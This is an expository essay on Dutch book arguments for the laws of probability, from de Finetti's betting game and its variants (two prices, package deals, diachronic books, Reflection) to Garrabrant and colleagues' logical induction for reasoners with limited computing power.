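De Finetti makes Mr B buy and sell at the same price. Dealers seldom do this, for ordinary reasons. One, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Darrell Rowbottom, is that the seller of a bet collects cash now and may have to pay later, whereas the buyer pays now and waits for any payout.

The statisticians Cedric Smith, in 1961, and Peter Walley, in 1991, worked out what happens if a person's buying and selling prices can differ. Suppose Mr B will buy a $1 rain ticket for up to $0.40 and sell one for $0.70 or more. He will buy a $1 no-rain ticket for up to $0.30 and sell one for $0.60 or more. Someone with a credence of 0.50 in rain would expect to profit from every one of these trades, so no combination of them can lose money in every outcome. Mr B therefore can't be exploited, even though his prices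 don't give a single probability for rain.

At least one ordinary set of probabilities must still fit between his buying and selling prices. If he would buy each of the two tickets for $0.60, no set fits, and the bookmaker can sell him both and leave him with a loss. But he passes the test if he offers to buy every uncertain ticket for nothing and sell it for $1, although he will then hardly ever trade.

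With two prices, he can also treat the same trade in two ways, which Ramsey would have called absurd. Selling a no-rain ticket for $0.60 leaves him $0.60 up if it rains and $0.40 down if it doesn't, just as if he had bought a rain ticket for $0.40. Yet he could gladly buy the rain ticket at that price and refuse to sell the no-rain ticket for less than $0.75, and Ms A couldn't profit from the inconsistency. Walley excludes such prices by adding a condition that avoiding sure loss does not require, which is that an agent's prices take account of what its other prices already commit it to.

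The part of the case for two prices that concerns how dealers behave is descriptive. Walley also made the normative argument that people with very little evidence have no basis for naming an exact probability.

### Package deals

Additivity concerns at least two bets, so Ms A can enforce it only if Mr B follows the package principle and values a collection of bets at the sum of their individual values. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that Mr B need not do so. (Armendt, in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, finds the same objection in a 1978 paper by Henry Kyburg.) Hájek gives an example that doesn't depend on a shortage of money. He may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour lowers the value of a bet on her mood.

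If Ms A may offer only one bet, she can still enforce the other two axioms, but not additivity.

In *Coherence*, Skyrms replies that the objection rests on confusing two ways of combining bets. A bet that wins a sow and another that wins a boar may be worth more together than apart, because the pair can breed. Skyrms calls a bet that pays out both animals a *physical* aggregate. A *mathematical* aggregate is a bet whose payoff in each outcome has a utility equal to the sum of the utilities of the two separate payoffs, where *utility* is a number that represents how much the agent wants something. If rain and snow can't both happen, a bet that pays one unit of utility in either case is the mathematical aggregate of a one-unit bet on rain and a one-unit bet on snow. Anyone who prices it differently from the sum of those two bets has given the same arrangement two values. Skyrms compares the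 sow and boar to a quart of water and a quart of alcohol, which make less than two quarts of liquid when mixed but don't show that arithmetic is wrong.

This answers Schick's examples, but Ms A now has to deal in utility. Theorists usually define utilities by proving that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if it had both utilities and probabilities. Hájek points out that this proof already yields the laws of probability, so the Dutch book adds little. Skyrms partly accepts this and says that a serious critic of Dutch books has to question utility theory too.

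The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a related observation by Brian Hedden about how credences turn into prices. Suppose Mr B has a credence of 0.60 in rain and 0.60 in no rain. If he uses both to value a $1 rain ticket at price x, his expected gain is 0.60 × (1 − x) − 0.60 × x, which is zero when x is 0.50. He prices the other ticket at 0.50 as well, so Ms A can't exploit him. In the usual argument he pays $0.60, because his chance of losing is taken to be 1 − 0.60. This assumes that his credences in rain and no rain add up to 1, so the acceptance rule already contains part of the law that Ms A is supposed to enforce.

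### Which outcomes count?

Suppose Mr B sells two tickets on a painting, one for $0.40 that pays $1 once experts establish that it is by Vermeer, and one for $0.30 that pays $1 once they establish that it isn't. If one of the tickets must pay, Ms A can buy both for $0.70 and make $0.30. But if the experts may never settle the question, Ms A can no longer guarantee herself a profit, because it's possible that neither ticket pays and Mr B keeps the $0.70.

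Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that all Dutch books work like this, because a bet pays out only when someone has verified the outcome. On this view, the suitable logic is intuitionistic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Weatherson gave laws of probability based on this logic, and a Dutch book argument for them. Under these laws, "Vermeer or not Vermeer" can have a probability below 1. Mr B still can't price the two tickets at more than $1 together, and he can't value "by Vermeer" above "by a Dutch painter". If he valued them at $0.50 and $0.40, for example, Ms A would sell him the first ticket and buy the second from him. Whenever he collected on his ticket he would owe as much on hers, so he would lose at least $0.10.

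Weatherson restricts the bets for a descriptive reason, since nobody can pay out on a result that no one has established. De Finetti started from the same fact but kept classical logic and left unverifiable events out of the theory. Hájek notes that the Dutch book argument itself doesn't settle which logic to use.

Even in classical logic, it can be unclear which losses count as "sure". An ancient astronomer might reasonably give a credence of 0.30 to the evening star being the morning star. Both are Venus, and many philosophers hold that a thing is necessarily identical with itself, whatever people know about it. If Ms A may treat every such truth as settled in advance, she can pay the astronomer $0.30 for a ticket on the identity and collect $1 in every possible outcome. Hájek does not count a loss to such a bookmaker against the astronomer, because doubting the identity may be rational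 and, given the evidence, even rationally required.

### An opponent who wants him to win

Someone willing to buy or sell either rain ticket at $0.60 can sell both to a friendly Ms A for $1.20 and pay out only $1. Swapping the two sides of any Dutch book turns it into a guaranteed gain, which Hájek calls a Czech book. If the possibility of a sure loss shows that people ought to obey the laws of probability, the possibility of a sure gain seems to show that they ought to break them.

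The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Hájek's repair, which assumes that agents accept any bet that looks fair *or favourable* to them. A coherent Mr B who prices the tickets at $0.60 and $0.40 will then buy them if offered at $0.50 and $0.30, paying $0.80 in total and collecting $1. Since everybody can now make sure gains, they give no reason to be incoherent. Only people who break the laws of probability are still open to sure losses, because a coherent agent expects at least to break even on every trade it accepts.

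This is one of the cleaner repairs in the literature because it restores the asymmetry by widening the set of trades, without first deciding who is reasonable. It also shows that the argument is a limited guide to which odds make money in practice. Skyrms imagines someone who will only ever meet one bettor and knows that this bettor always runs Dutch books in reverse. That person would profit from posting incoherent odds.

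We can define coherence without the repair by considering only whether someone can lose for certain, not whether they can win for certain. The Czech book matters to anyone who also wants to recommend coherence.

### Trades before and after the evidence

In all these cases Ms A trades at a single time. Mr B could price rain at 0.60 on Monday and 0.10 on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, without breaking any law discussed so far. Kyburg, whom Skyrms quotes, thought this a serious gap, because probability matters to science largely for how evidence changes it.

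The usual rule for changing credences is *conditionalization*. A person's credence in A given E, written P(A|E), is their credence in A supposing that E is true. Someone who learns E, and nothing more, should adopt their old P(A|E) as their new credence in A. David Lewis devised a betting strategy against people who plan to do anything else, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Let E be "tonight's forecast predicts rain" and A be "it rains tomorrow". Mr B has P(E) = 0.5 and P(A|E) = 0.8, but he plans to move only to 0.6 if the forecast predicts rain. This afternoon Ms A sells him three tickets at his own prices:

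| Ticket | Price |
|---|---|
| $1 if the forecast predicts rain and it rains | $0.40 |
| $0.80 if the forecast does not predict rain | $0.40 |
| $0.20 if the forecast predicts rain | $0.10 |

He has paid $0.90. If the forecast does not predict rain, he collects $0.80 and is down $0.10. If it does, he collects $0.20, and his first ticket now pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Ms A buys that ticket back at his new price of $0.60. He has then collected $0.80 in total, so he is again down $0.10 whether or not it rains.

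The first two tickets together make a *conditional bet*. He pays $0.80 for a $1 ticket on rain and gets his money back if the forecast doesn't predict it. According to Skyrms, Mr B's real fault is having two prices for this bet. He will make it at 0.80 this afternoon, and he is committed to making it at 0.60 if he waits. The third ticket only spreads the loss, so that he loses money whether or not the forecast predicts rain. Had he planned to move above 0.80, Ms A would have reversed the first two sales and the later buy-back, but still sold him a small ticket on the forecast predicting rain, to spread the loss. If he plans to move to exactly 0.80, she cannot guarantee herself a profit, and Skyrms proved the general version of that result.

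Mr B might foresee the loss and decline the tickets, since he can work out this afternoon that they cost $0.90 and will bring in exactly $0.80. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher made this objection, and Hájek reports that Skyrms answered it in 1993 with a strategy that takes money from Mr B anyway. Maher then replied that accepting a sure loss is not always irrational, though it is irrational to choose an act when another available act does better in every outcome.

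The strategy also assumes that Mr B has a plan and that Ms A knows it. If he instead waits to see how he feels, his probability may jump to 0.90 when the forecast predicts rain. If Ms A bought back the ticket at that price, he would be $0.20 ahead. Hájek still counts him as exploitable, because Ms A could have made the right trades by luck. Bas van Fraassen denies that rationality requires people to follow any rule for changing their minds, and someone who agrees will give little weight to a loss that depends on Ms A's luck.

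Lewis also assumed that the possible pieces of evidence form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that the result can reverse when they overlap, so that people who conditionalize lose for certain and some who don't are safe. For example, Mr B thinks it 50% likely that an airline has cancelled his flight, and the airline will text him if it has. If the text comes, he becomes certain that the flight is cancelled. If it doesn't, he fails to notice its absence, learns nothing and stays at 50%. Learning nothing is compatible with a cancelled flight, so his two possible pieces of evidence overlap.

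In the morning Ms A buys a $1 ticket on cancellation from him for $0.50. If no text has come by noon, she sells him two such tickets for $0.50 each. If the airline has cancelled the flight, he received $0.50 and owes $1. If it hasn't, he keeps the first $0.50 but has spent $1 on two losing tickets. He loses $0.50 either way. He would have been safe if he had dropped his price to zero at noon.

The obvious advice is to treat the silence as evidence, which restores the partition. Gallow replies that the possible evidence does overlap in some situations. Whether to build a partition into the test depends partly on whether Mr B misses the silence because he reasons badly or because he can't observe it.

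Lewis's strategy also works only when the evidence is learned with certainty. Richard Jeffrey gave an example where it isn't, in which glimpsing a piece of cloth by candlelight might raise someone's credence that it is green without making them certain. Jeffrey's rule for such cases keeps the conditional credences fixed. If Mr B hears the forecast through static, his credence that it predicted rain might rise from 0.5 to 0.7. If his credence in rain is 0.8 given that prediction and 0.2 without it, his new credence in rain is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. Armendt and Skyrms found Dutch book arguments for this rule too, with some extra assumptions. Lewis regarded the rule as a fallback for less than ideal agents because he thought ideal ones learn by becoming certain, but the betting argument doesn't establish that view of evidence.

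### What may the bookmaker know?

In 1984 van Fraassen used the same kind of strategy to defend a more surprising rule. *Reflection* requires you to defer to your future self as you would to an expert. Your credence in X today, given that your credence in X tomorrow will be x, must be x.

David Christensen's best-known counterexample is a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose Mr B thinks it 50% likely that someone will slip him the drug tonight, in which case his credence tomorrow that he can fly will be 0.91. His credence today that he could fly, given that he will have that credence tomorrow, is 0.01. Reflection would absurdly require him to raise it to 0.91.

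Ms A can still take his money. Today she buys from him, for $0.01, a ticket that pays $1 if he can fly, with the bet called off if nobody drugs him. She also sells him, for $0.45, a ticket that pays $0.90 if someone drugs him. If nobody does, he loses $0.45. If someone does, he collects $0.90 and then pays $0.91 for a ticket on his being able to fly, which cancels the one he sold. He again loses $0.45, since $0.01 − $0.45 + $0.90 − $0.91 = −$0.45.

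Christensen compared such a person to a married couple. Suppose a husband prices a rain ticket at $0.40 and his wife prices it at $0.60. Ms A buys from him and sells to her, leaving the household $0.20 poorer whatever the weather. Nobody concludes that either spouse is irrational, and Christensen sees no more reason to demand that one person's opinions agree at different times. The comparison is weaker against Lewis's strategy, because there Mr B holds the plan and the conflicting price on the same afternoon. The example shows that the verdict also depends on who counts as one agent, which is not among the four settings of an inexploitability criterion.

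Others have tried to rule out the bookmaker who exploits violations of Reflection while keeping the one who exploits failures to conditionalize. In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Mahtani discusses a proposal by Rachael Briggs that depends on what the agent actually does later. On this proposal, someone who suspects that they will reason badly tomorrow, but in fact conditionalizes, is self-doubting and not incoherent. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) faults van Fraassen's argument for assuming that agents are infallible (roughly, about their own credences). Without that assumption, someone who violates Reflection but conditionalizes and obeys the probability axioms faces no sure loss, while someone who updates by another rule still does. Neither proposal does much to defend Mr B if he really does take the drug and loses his $0.45, though few people would blame him for doubting his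 future self the night before.

Mahtani's own solution, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, is modelled on logical inconsistency. Sentences are logically inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. Mahtani counts an agent as incoherent only if the agent would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. A losing pair of bets on "rain" and "no rain" passes this test, since the loss doesn't depend on what "rain" means. The Reflection book fails it because, if "my credence tomorrow will be 0.91" is reinterpreted as a claim about the price of fish, Ms A can no longer infer from the condition on today's bets what Mr B will pay tomorrow.

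Mahtani hasn't simply tailored this test to the usual opinions, because its motive doesn't depend on the drug case and it leaves open whether there is a good Dutch book argument for conditionalization. Still, Mahtani begins the paper by dividing the results of Dutch book arguments into those philosophers want and those they don't.

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock proposed a simpler restriction, that the bookmaker may know no more than the agent. This makes no difference when all the bets happen at once, because better information doesn't create a loss in every possible outcome. It matters when Ms A can wait to bet until she learns more. Suppose Mr B prices heads at $0.50 and she sees the coin land before he does. She buys his ticket if it landed heads and sells him one if it landed tails. He loses $0.50 either way, and he would be sure to lose something at any price strictly between $0 and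 $1. Hitchcock's rule excludes this version of Ms A, and arguably also the one who noticed that no text had come from the airline.

This condition doesn't exclude the bookmaker with the flying tickets. Today she and Mr B both know about the drug, and tomorrow they will both know what he will pay. She doesn't have to know whether he can fly. Even if she had taken the drug herself and thought $0.91 a fair price, she would still sell him the ticket.

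Forgetting causes the same difficulty. Suppose Mr B had eggs for breakfast and is certain of it, but knows that in a year he will have forgotten and will give it a credence of 0.20. Today Ms A sells him, for $1, a ticket that pays $1 if he had eggs, and next year she buys it back for $0.20. By then she may have forgotten his breakfast too, as long as she remembers to buy back the ticket. He loses $0.80 because he has an ordinary memory. Anyone who wants to excuse him needs a reason other than the bookmaker's superior knowledge, and the most obvious is that there is nothing wrong with him.

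### Can anyone withstand them all?

No one who learns by conditionalizing can withstand both Lewis's bookmaker and the one Abner Shimony considered in 1955. Shimony's bookmaker, Ms A, is content with bets that she can't lose and might win. To withstand her, Mr B must never be certain of anything that could be false. But conditionalizing on tonight's forecast makes him certain of what it predicted, so he will pay $1 for a ticket on that prediction, which at best returns his dollar. Hájek excuses Mr B on the grounds that he can consistently admit the losing outcome is possible and still not worry about it, since he is sure it won't happen.

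Hájek also describes a puzzle. Suppose Mr B violates additivity but always conditionalizes. One theorem proves that someone can make a Dutch book against him, but the converse theorem for conditionalization seems to prove that no one can. The converse theorem must therefore apply only to bookmakers who exploit only failures to conditionalize, or only to agents who obey every other rule. "Inexploitable" has a definite meaning only when the bookmakers are specified.

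| Power granted to Ms A | Rule obtained for Mr B | Reason for granting or denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite set of bets, at one price for buying and selling | Finitely additive probability | De Finetti's starting point |
| Infinitely many bets, with a cap on the running total | Countable additivity | Some deny it because the even-handed lottery seems permissible |
| Infinitely many bets, with no cap | No useful rule, since countably additive prices fail too | A test that almost everyone fails sorts nobody |
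| Bets only at Mr B's separate buying and selling prices | Some set of probabilities fits between the prices | Dealers quote two prices, and thin evidence seems to justify it |
| One bet only | Prices from 0 to 1, and 1 for certainties | People have good reasons to value packages differently |
| Bets that pay only on verified outcomes | Intuitionistic probability | Nobody can settle the others |
| Bets that benefit Mr B | Breaking the laws can pay | Hájek's repair makes sure gains available to everyone |
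| Trades before and after the evidence, against a known plan | Conditionalization, if the evidence forms a partition | The plan gives one bet two prices |
| Trades that depend on Mr B's own future credences | Reflection | Many deny it because the drugged or forgetful agent seems reasonable |
| Bets that she can't lose and might win | No certainty about anything that could be false | Certainty after learning seems harmless |

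Every rule in the table also requires Mr B to recognise every logical truth, and Ms A needs some of the same skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara for the point that a Dutch book may depend on a very complicated logical truth. If Ms A hasn't worked out that truth, she can't use it to exploit his incoherent prices.

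## How can a reasoner with limited computing power count as inexploitable?

Suppose Mr B does not know the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. He prices a $1 ticket on its being a 7 at $0.10, which seems sensible, since there are ten digits and he has no reason to favour any of them. Ms A has a program that calculates the digit. If it is a 7, she buys the ticket from him for $0.10 and collects $1. Otherwise, she sells him the ticket and keeps his $0.10. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could not have been different, so Mr B loses in every possible outcome.

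The laws of probability also rule out a credence of 0.10 in the 7, whatever the digit is. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2", so Mr B has to be as sure of the 7 as he is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is anything else, he has to give the 7 no credence at all. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits Ellery Eells with the general point that a bookmaker can exploit Mr B by knowing just one logical fact that he doesn't. To withstand every such bookmaker, he would need *logical omniscience*, which means knowing every logical consequence of what he believes.

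No computer program can work out, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. So any program that puts a price on every such statement is incoherent by the classical test.

Yet some opinions about unproved statements seem better than others. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which remained unproved. They trace the problem back at least to I. J. Good, who proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950. Ian Hacking discussed another in 1967, along with weaker versions of the Dutch book test. One common approach lets Mr B ignore an implication until someone proves it. This permits his price of $0.10, but it would also permit $0.99, because it gives no guidance on what to think before then.

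Garrabrant and colleagues allow a reasoner to lose money through ignorance for a while. They count it as exploitable only if someone with modest computing power could keep profiting from it forever. A reasoner can therefore pass this test despite setting an absurd price on a bet about one digit, but not if it habitually sets such prices.

### Prices, proofs and traders

In the theory, a reasoner gives every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a price between 0 and 1 each day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a huge spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. Writing the prices down separates what the reasoner already thinks from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long sum.

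Theorems come from a *deductive process*, a program that releases a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner prices sentences sensibly long before the process releases them.

A *world* is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is still open on day n if it makes all the released sentences true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. If the process has released nothing about two sentences, φ and ψ, all four combinations of their truth values are open. If it releases "φ or ψ" on day 5, the combination in which both are false closes. If it releases "not both φ and ψ" on day 9, two combinations remain. The test is deliberately shallow, because a limited reasoner can't search for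 every hidden contradiction but can run through the truth values of a finite list of sentences. A world in which the same digit of π is both a 7 and a 3 therefore stays open until the process has released enough to exclude it.

A *trader* is a rule that produces an order each day to buy or sell shares in sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner has to fill every order at that day's prices. A trader may use very little information. For example, one trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which means the same thing. If φ is three cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.03 shares of φ and sells 0.03 shares of "not not φ". It makes money from the mismatch whether or not φ is true.

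The definition puts two restrictions on traders. Orders must vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in a price can't make a trader switch abruptly from buying to selling. Traders must also be *efficiently computable*, meaning that the number of steps a trader needs to write down its order for day n can't grow faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. Under an n³ limit, a trader can do a thousand times as much calculation on day 100 as on day 10.

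To find a trader's net worth on day n, choose a world that is still open. Add up the trader's cash, which is negative if it has spent more than it has received, and $1 for every share it owns in a sentence that is true in that world. Then subtract $1 for every such share it has sold. Different open worlds usually give different totals. The trader *exploits* the prices if two things hold:

- For some amount b, its net worth never falls below −b on any day, in any world open on that day.
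- For every amount g, however large, its net worth exceeds g on some day, in some world open on that day.

A trader exploits a sequence of prices if the trader's possible losses have a limit and its possible gains have none. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

| Setting | De Finetti's betting game | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
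| Exploiter class | Anyone who knows the agent's prices | Efficiently computable traders whose orders vary continuously with prices |
| Acceptance rule | The agent takes any finite set of bets at its prices, all at one time | The reasoner fills every trader's order every day, at that day's prices |
| Winning condition | The opponent gains in every possible outcome | The trader's possible losses have a limit and its possible gains have none |
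| Settlement rule | Bets pay out on events that someone can verify | Shares have a value in every world that the released theorems leave open |

### What replaces the sure loss

Suppose the process releases "1 + 1 = 2" on day 30, but Mr B prices it at $0.90 every day forever. A trader buys one share a day. By day 29 it has spent $26.10, all of which it would lose in an open world where 1 + 1 is not 2. This is its largest possible loss. From day 30 onwards, each share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader is ten cents ahead on every share it owns. Its total gain is $3 by day 30 and $100 by day 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit, so the trader exploits Mr B.

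Raising the price to $0.99 doesn't help, since a gain of a cent a day also grows without limit. Even a price that rises towards $1 can rise too slowly. If Mr B's price on day n is 1/n of a dollar below $1, a trader who starts on day 30 gains 1/30 + 1/31 + 1/32 and so on, which also grows without limit.

The limit on losses distinguishes exploitation from gambling. Suppose the process never proves or refutes φ, and Mr B prices it at $0.50. On day 1,000, a trader that buys a share a day is $500 ahead in the worlds where φ is true and $500 behind in the worlds where φ is false. Its possible losses grow as fast as its possible gains, so it does not exploit him.

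The test is forgiving because a trader must make unlimited gains to count as exploiting the reasoner. Mr B can lose money on the 87,653rd digit of π, and on a million other digits, while he learns. He can still pass if there is a Dutch book against him on day 12, as long as no trader can keep profiting from his mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, the sequence of prices would still be a logical inductor.

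In another respect the test is stricter than de Finetti's, because the trader's gains only have to be possible. Suppose Mr B's language has sentences about an endless series of coin tosses that the process never settles, and he always prices them as if the coin is fair. He prices heads on the first toss at $0.50, heads on the first two at $0.25, heads on the first three at $0.125, and so on. These prices are coherent. On day n, a trader buys one share in "the first n tosses all land heads". It never spends more than $1 in total, but in a world where every toss lands heads, it owns n winning shares by day n. The trader therefore exploits him, even though it never collects any money because the bets are never settled.

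To withstand this trader, Mr B must keep a fixed credence above zero that the coin always lands heads. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the limit a logical inductor does this for every consistent pattern that a program can list. De Finetti's definition doesn't require this open-mindedness about simple patterns. Here the requirement comes from the winning condition, which resembles that of Shimony's bookmaker, who was content with bets that she couldn't lose and might win.

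The coin example also depends on the settlement rule. De Finetti excluded events that nobody could verify, but in logical induction, shares in a sentence have value even if the process never settles it. A trader might buy ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in all. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every open world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even if neither sentence is ever proved.

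### How the laws of probability return

Although the test doesn't include the laws of probability, a logical inductor's prices must obey them in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by describing, for each kind of violation, a trader that would exploit it.

Every price in an inexploitable market must settle down to a limit. If a price kept falling to $0.40 and rising to $0.60, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and make $0.20 each time. By never holding more than one share, the trader would keep its risk small and still make unlimited gains. If it instead kept increasing its orders, say from 10 shares to 100 to 1,000, its possible losses would have no limit.

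That limit is 1 for a theorem, because otherwise a trader could exploit the reasoner by buying a share every day, like the trader who bought "1 + 1 = 2". It is 0 for a sentence that the process refutes, because otherwise another trader could exploit the reasoner by selling a share every day.

A trader can exploit prices that violate additivity with three trades. Suppose the process has shown that φ and ψ can't both be true, and their prices settle at $0.50 and $0.30, but the price of "φ or ψ" settles at $0.70. These are the numbers Mr B posted for his football match, and the trader makes the same trades as Ms A, which leave it ten cents ahead in every open world. Because the prices have settled, the trader can repeat these trades every day, where Ms A needed to make them only once, and its gains have no limit.

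This trader has to wait until the process has excluded "both" and the prices are close to their limits, and there may be no way to know when that will be. But the criterion covers all efficiently computable traders, including one that has the right starting day written into its program, whether or not anyone can identify it.

Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that prices with these three properties amount to a probability distribution over all consistent worlds. A logical inductor is therefore coherent in the classical sense in the limit, though it may not be on any particular day.

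### Building prices that no trader can exploit

The test is useful to a limited reasoner only if some program can pass it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a program exists for every deductive process by showing how to construct it.

Their algorithm starts by listing all the efficiently computable traders. There is no general way to tell from a program's code how long it will run, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program does not produce a valid order within its time limit, it makes no trade that day.

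The algorithm then gives copies of each trader different budgets, so that one copy may lose at most $1, another at most $2, and so on. If an order could take a copy over its budget in some open world, the algorithm shrinks the order. A copy that has already used up its budget in some open world stops trading. A trader who exploits the prices can still do so under these budgets, because its possible losses have a limit and a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.

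Next, the algorithm merges all these copies into a single "trading firm". Trader number k joins on day k, and its copy with a budget of b dollars trades at 1/2^(k+b) of its normal size. The firm can therefore lose at most $2 in total. But if any copy exploits the prices, so does the firm. For example, the $5 copy of trader number 10 trades at 1/32,768 of its normal size, but if its gains would be unlimited at normal size, they are still unlimited at this fraction.

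That leaves only one opponent, and the algorithm can work out in advance how the firm's order will depend on the prices. On day n, the algorithm posts prices at which the order gains at most 1/2^n dollars in any world, so the firm can't gain more than $1 in total. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any trader on the list.

The case of a single sentence shows why such prices exist. Suppose the firm orders 3 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p. It would buy 0.3 shares at $0.50 and sell 0.3 shares at $0.70, so the algorithm posts $0.60, where the firm doesn't trade. If the firm would buy at every price, the algorithm posts $1, because nobody can profit by buying a share for $1. If the firm would sell at every price, the algorithm posts $0.

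With many sentences, the firm's order for one of them may depend on the prices of all the others. The proof uses a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The firm's orders change continuously with the prices, so the rule is continuous too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't gain in any world. A computer may not be able to write these prices down exactly, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

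Theorems affect prices only through the traders' budgets, not through this search. When the process releases a theorem, it rules out the worlds in which that theorem is false. Traders who sold the theorem run short of money, and those who bought it have more to spend. The firm's later orders therefore give more weight to the traders who were right.

Without continuity, there might be no safe prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below $0.50, which logicians can construct in arithmetic. If traders could switch abruptly, one of them could buy a share of χ at any price below $0.50 and sell one at any other price, and Mr B would lose whatever price he posted. If he posts $0.49, χ is true and the trader gains $0.51. If he posts $0.50, χ is false and the trader gains $0.50. A continuous trader that buys at $0.49 and sells at $0.51 must do neither at some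 price in between, and Mr B can post that price.

Continuity means, in effect, that traders see prices only to a limited precision. For a series of sentences like χ, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices approach $0.50. If each sentence is true only when its price is below $0.80, they approach $0.80. The prices get so close to these values that no trader in the class can profit from knowing which side they will fall on. Abrupt traders are excluded, just as Ms A is denied an infinite series of uncapped bets, because nobody could withstand either.

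Conversely, any inexploitable prices, whatever their source, are the prices of some market that contains all the efficiently computable traders. To construct this market, we give each trader a budget and scale it down until all the traders' possible gains add up to a finite amount. We can do this because no trader's gains are unlimited. We then add one more trader that takes the other side of all their orders. Purchases and sales balance at the given prices, and the extra trader loses only what the others gain, so a finite budget is enough. If the prices were exploitable, the extra trader would go broke. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at $0.90, the extra trader would have to keep selling shares at a loss of ten cents each forever.

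The result does not imply that a reasoner must simulate a market to count as inexploitable. It also leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the extra trader, so logical inductors can differ greatly in ways that no efficient trader can profit from.

### What a logical inductor learns

A lazy reasoner could price every sentence at $0 until the process releases it, and then switch to $1. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but traders could exploit it.

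A slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input even though no general proof of this exists. For any particular input, the statement "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it by running the program might take a million days. A trader could buy one of these statements from the lazy reasoner for nothing, wait for the proof, gain $1, and then buy another. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the nth statement, on day n, approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs take. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

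The program's three possible outputs also have separate prices, whose sum must approach 1 well before anyone knows which output is correct.

A logical inductor learns frequencies for facts that follow no usable pattern. Suppose a list contains digits of π so far out that no efficient method can predict them. If a tenth of them are 7s, and no efficient rule can pick out a sublist where 7s are more or less common, then the price on day n of "the nth digit on the list is a 7" must approach $0.10 as n grows. If the price kept dropping to $0.08, a trader could buy each time and gain an average of two cents a share, because about one share in ten would pay $1. Mr B's first guess about the 87,653rd digit was therefore the right sort of guess, although the theorem is about long lists and doesn't cover any single digit. The example also assumes that the digits really are this hard to predict.

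A logical inductor's calibration is guaranteed only in a limited sense. Among the sentences it prices near $0.80, the proportion that are true approaches about 80% if that proportion converges, but it may not converge. Suppose a billion sentences in a row are all true if one distant digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who prices each of them at $0.50 is being sensible, but its record on them will look badly calibrated whichever way the digit turns out.

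Some prices concern the reasoner itself. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem that resembles van Fraassen's rule of Reflection. Roughly, a logical inductor's present probability for a sentence, given that the sentence's later price will be above $0.95, is at least about 0.95. Paradoxical sentences are an exception, such as one that is true only if its later price is below $0.50. Given that its later price will be exactly $0.50, the sentence is false, so the reasoner's present probability for it is close to zero. Christensen's drug is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the theorem covers only reasoners whose later prices also belong to a logical inductor, and it permits large errors on any finite number of days.

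A logical inductor's confidence in arithmetic is similarly high but limited. If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n grows. But the price of "arithmetic is consistent" never approaches $1, because the process never proves it, and a trader could exploit a reasoner who became certain of it without a proof.

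### What it costs, and what it leaves out

Nearly all these guarantees concern the long run, and there is no general way to calculate how long that is. Suppose a program could calculate deadlines for every sentence, by which its price, if it was a theorem, would be above $0.90, then above $0.99, and so on. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against the deadlines. If the sentence was a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it wasn't, its price would converge to a limit below $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. But no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

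The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. If the firm's order involves 40 sentences, checking a single list of prices may mean going through 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but whose basic idea is now common in statistics and machine learning. In their shorter paper, they add that the way the algorithm updates its prices is not very transparent.

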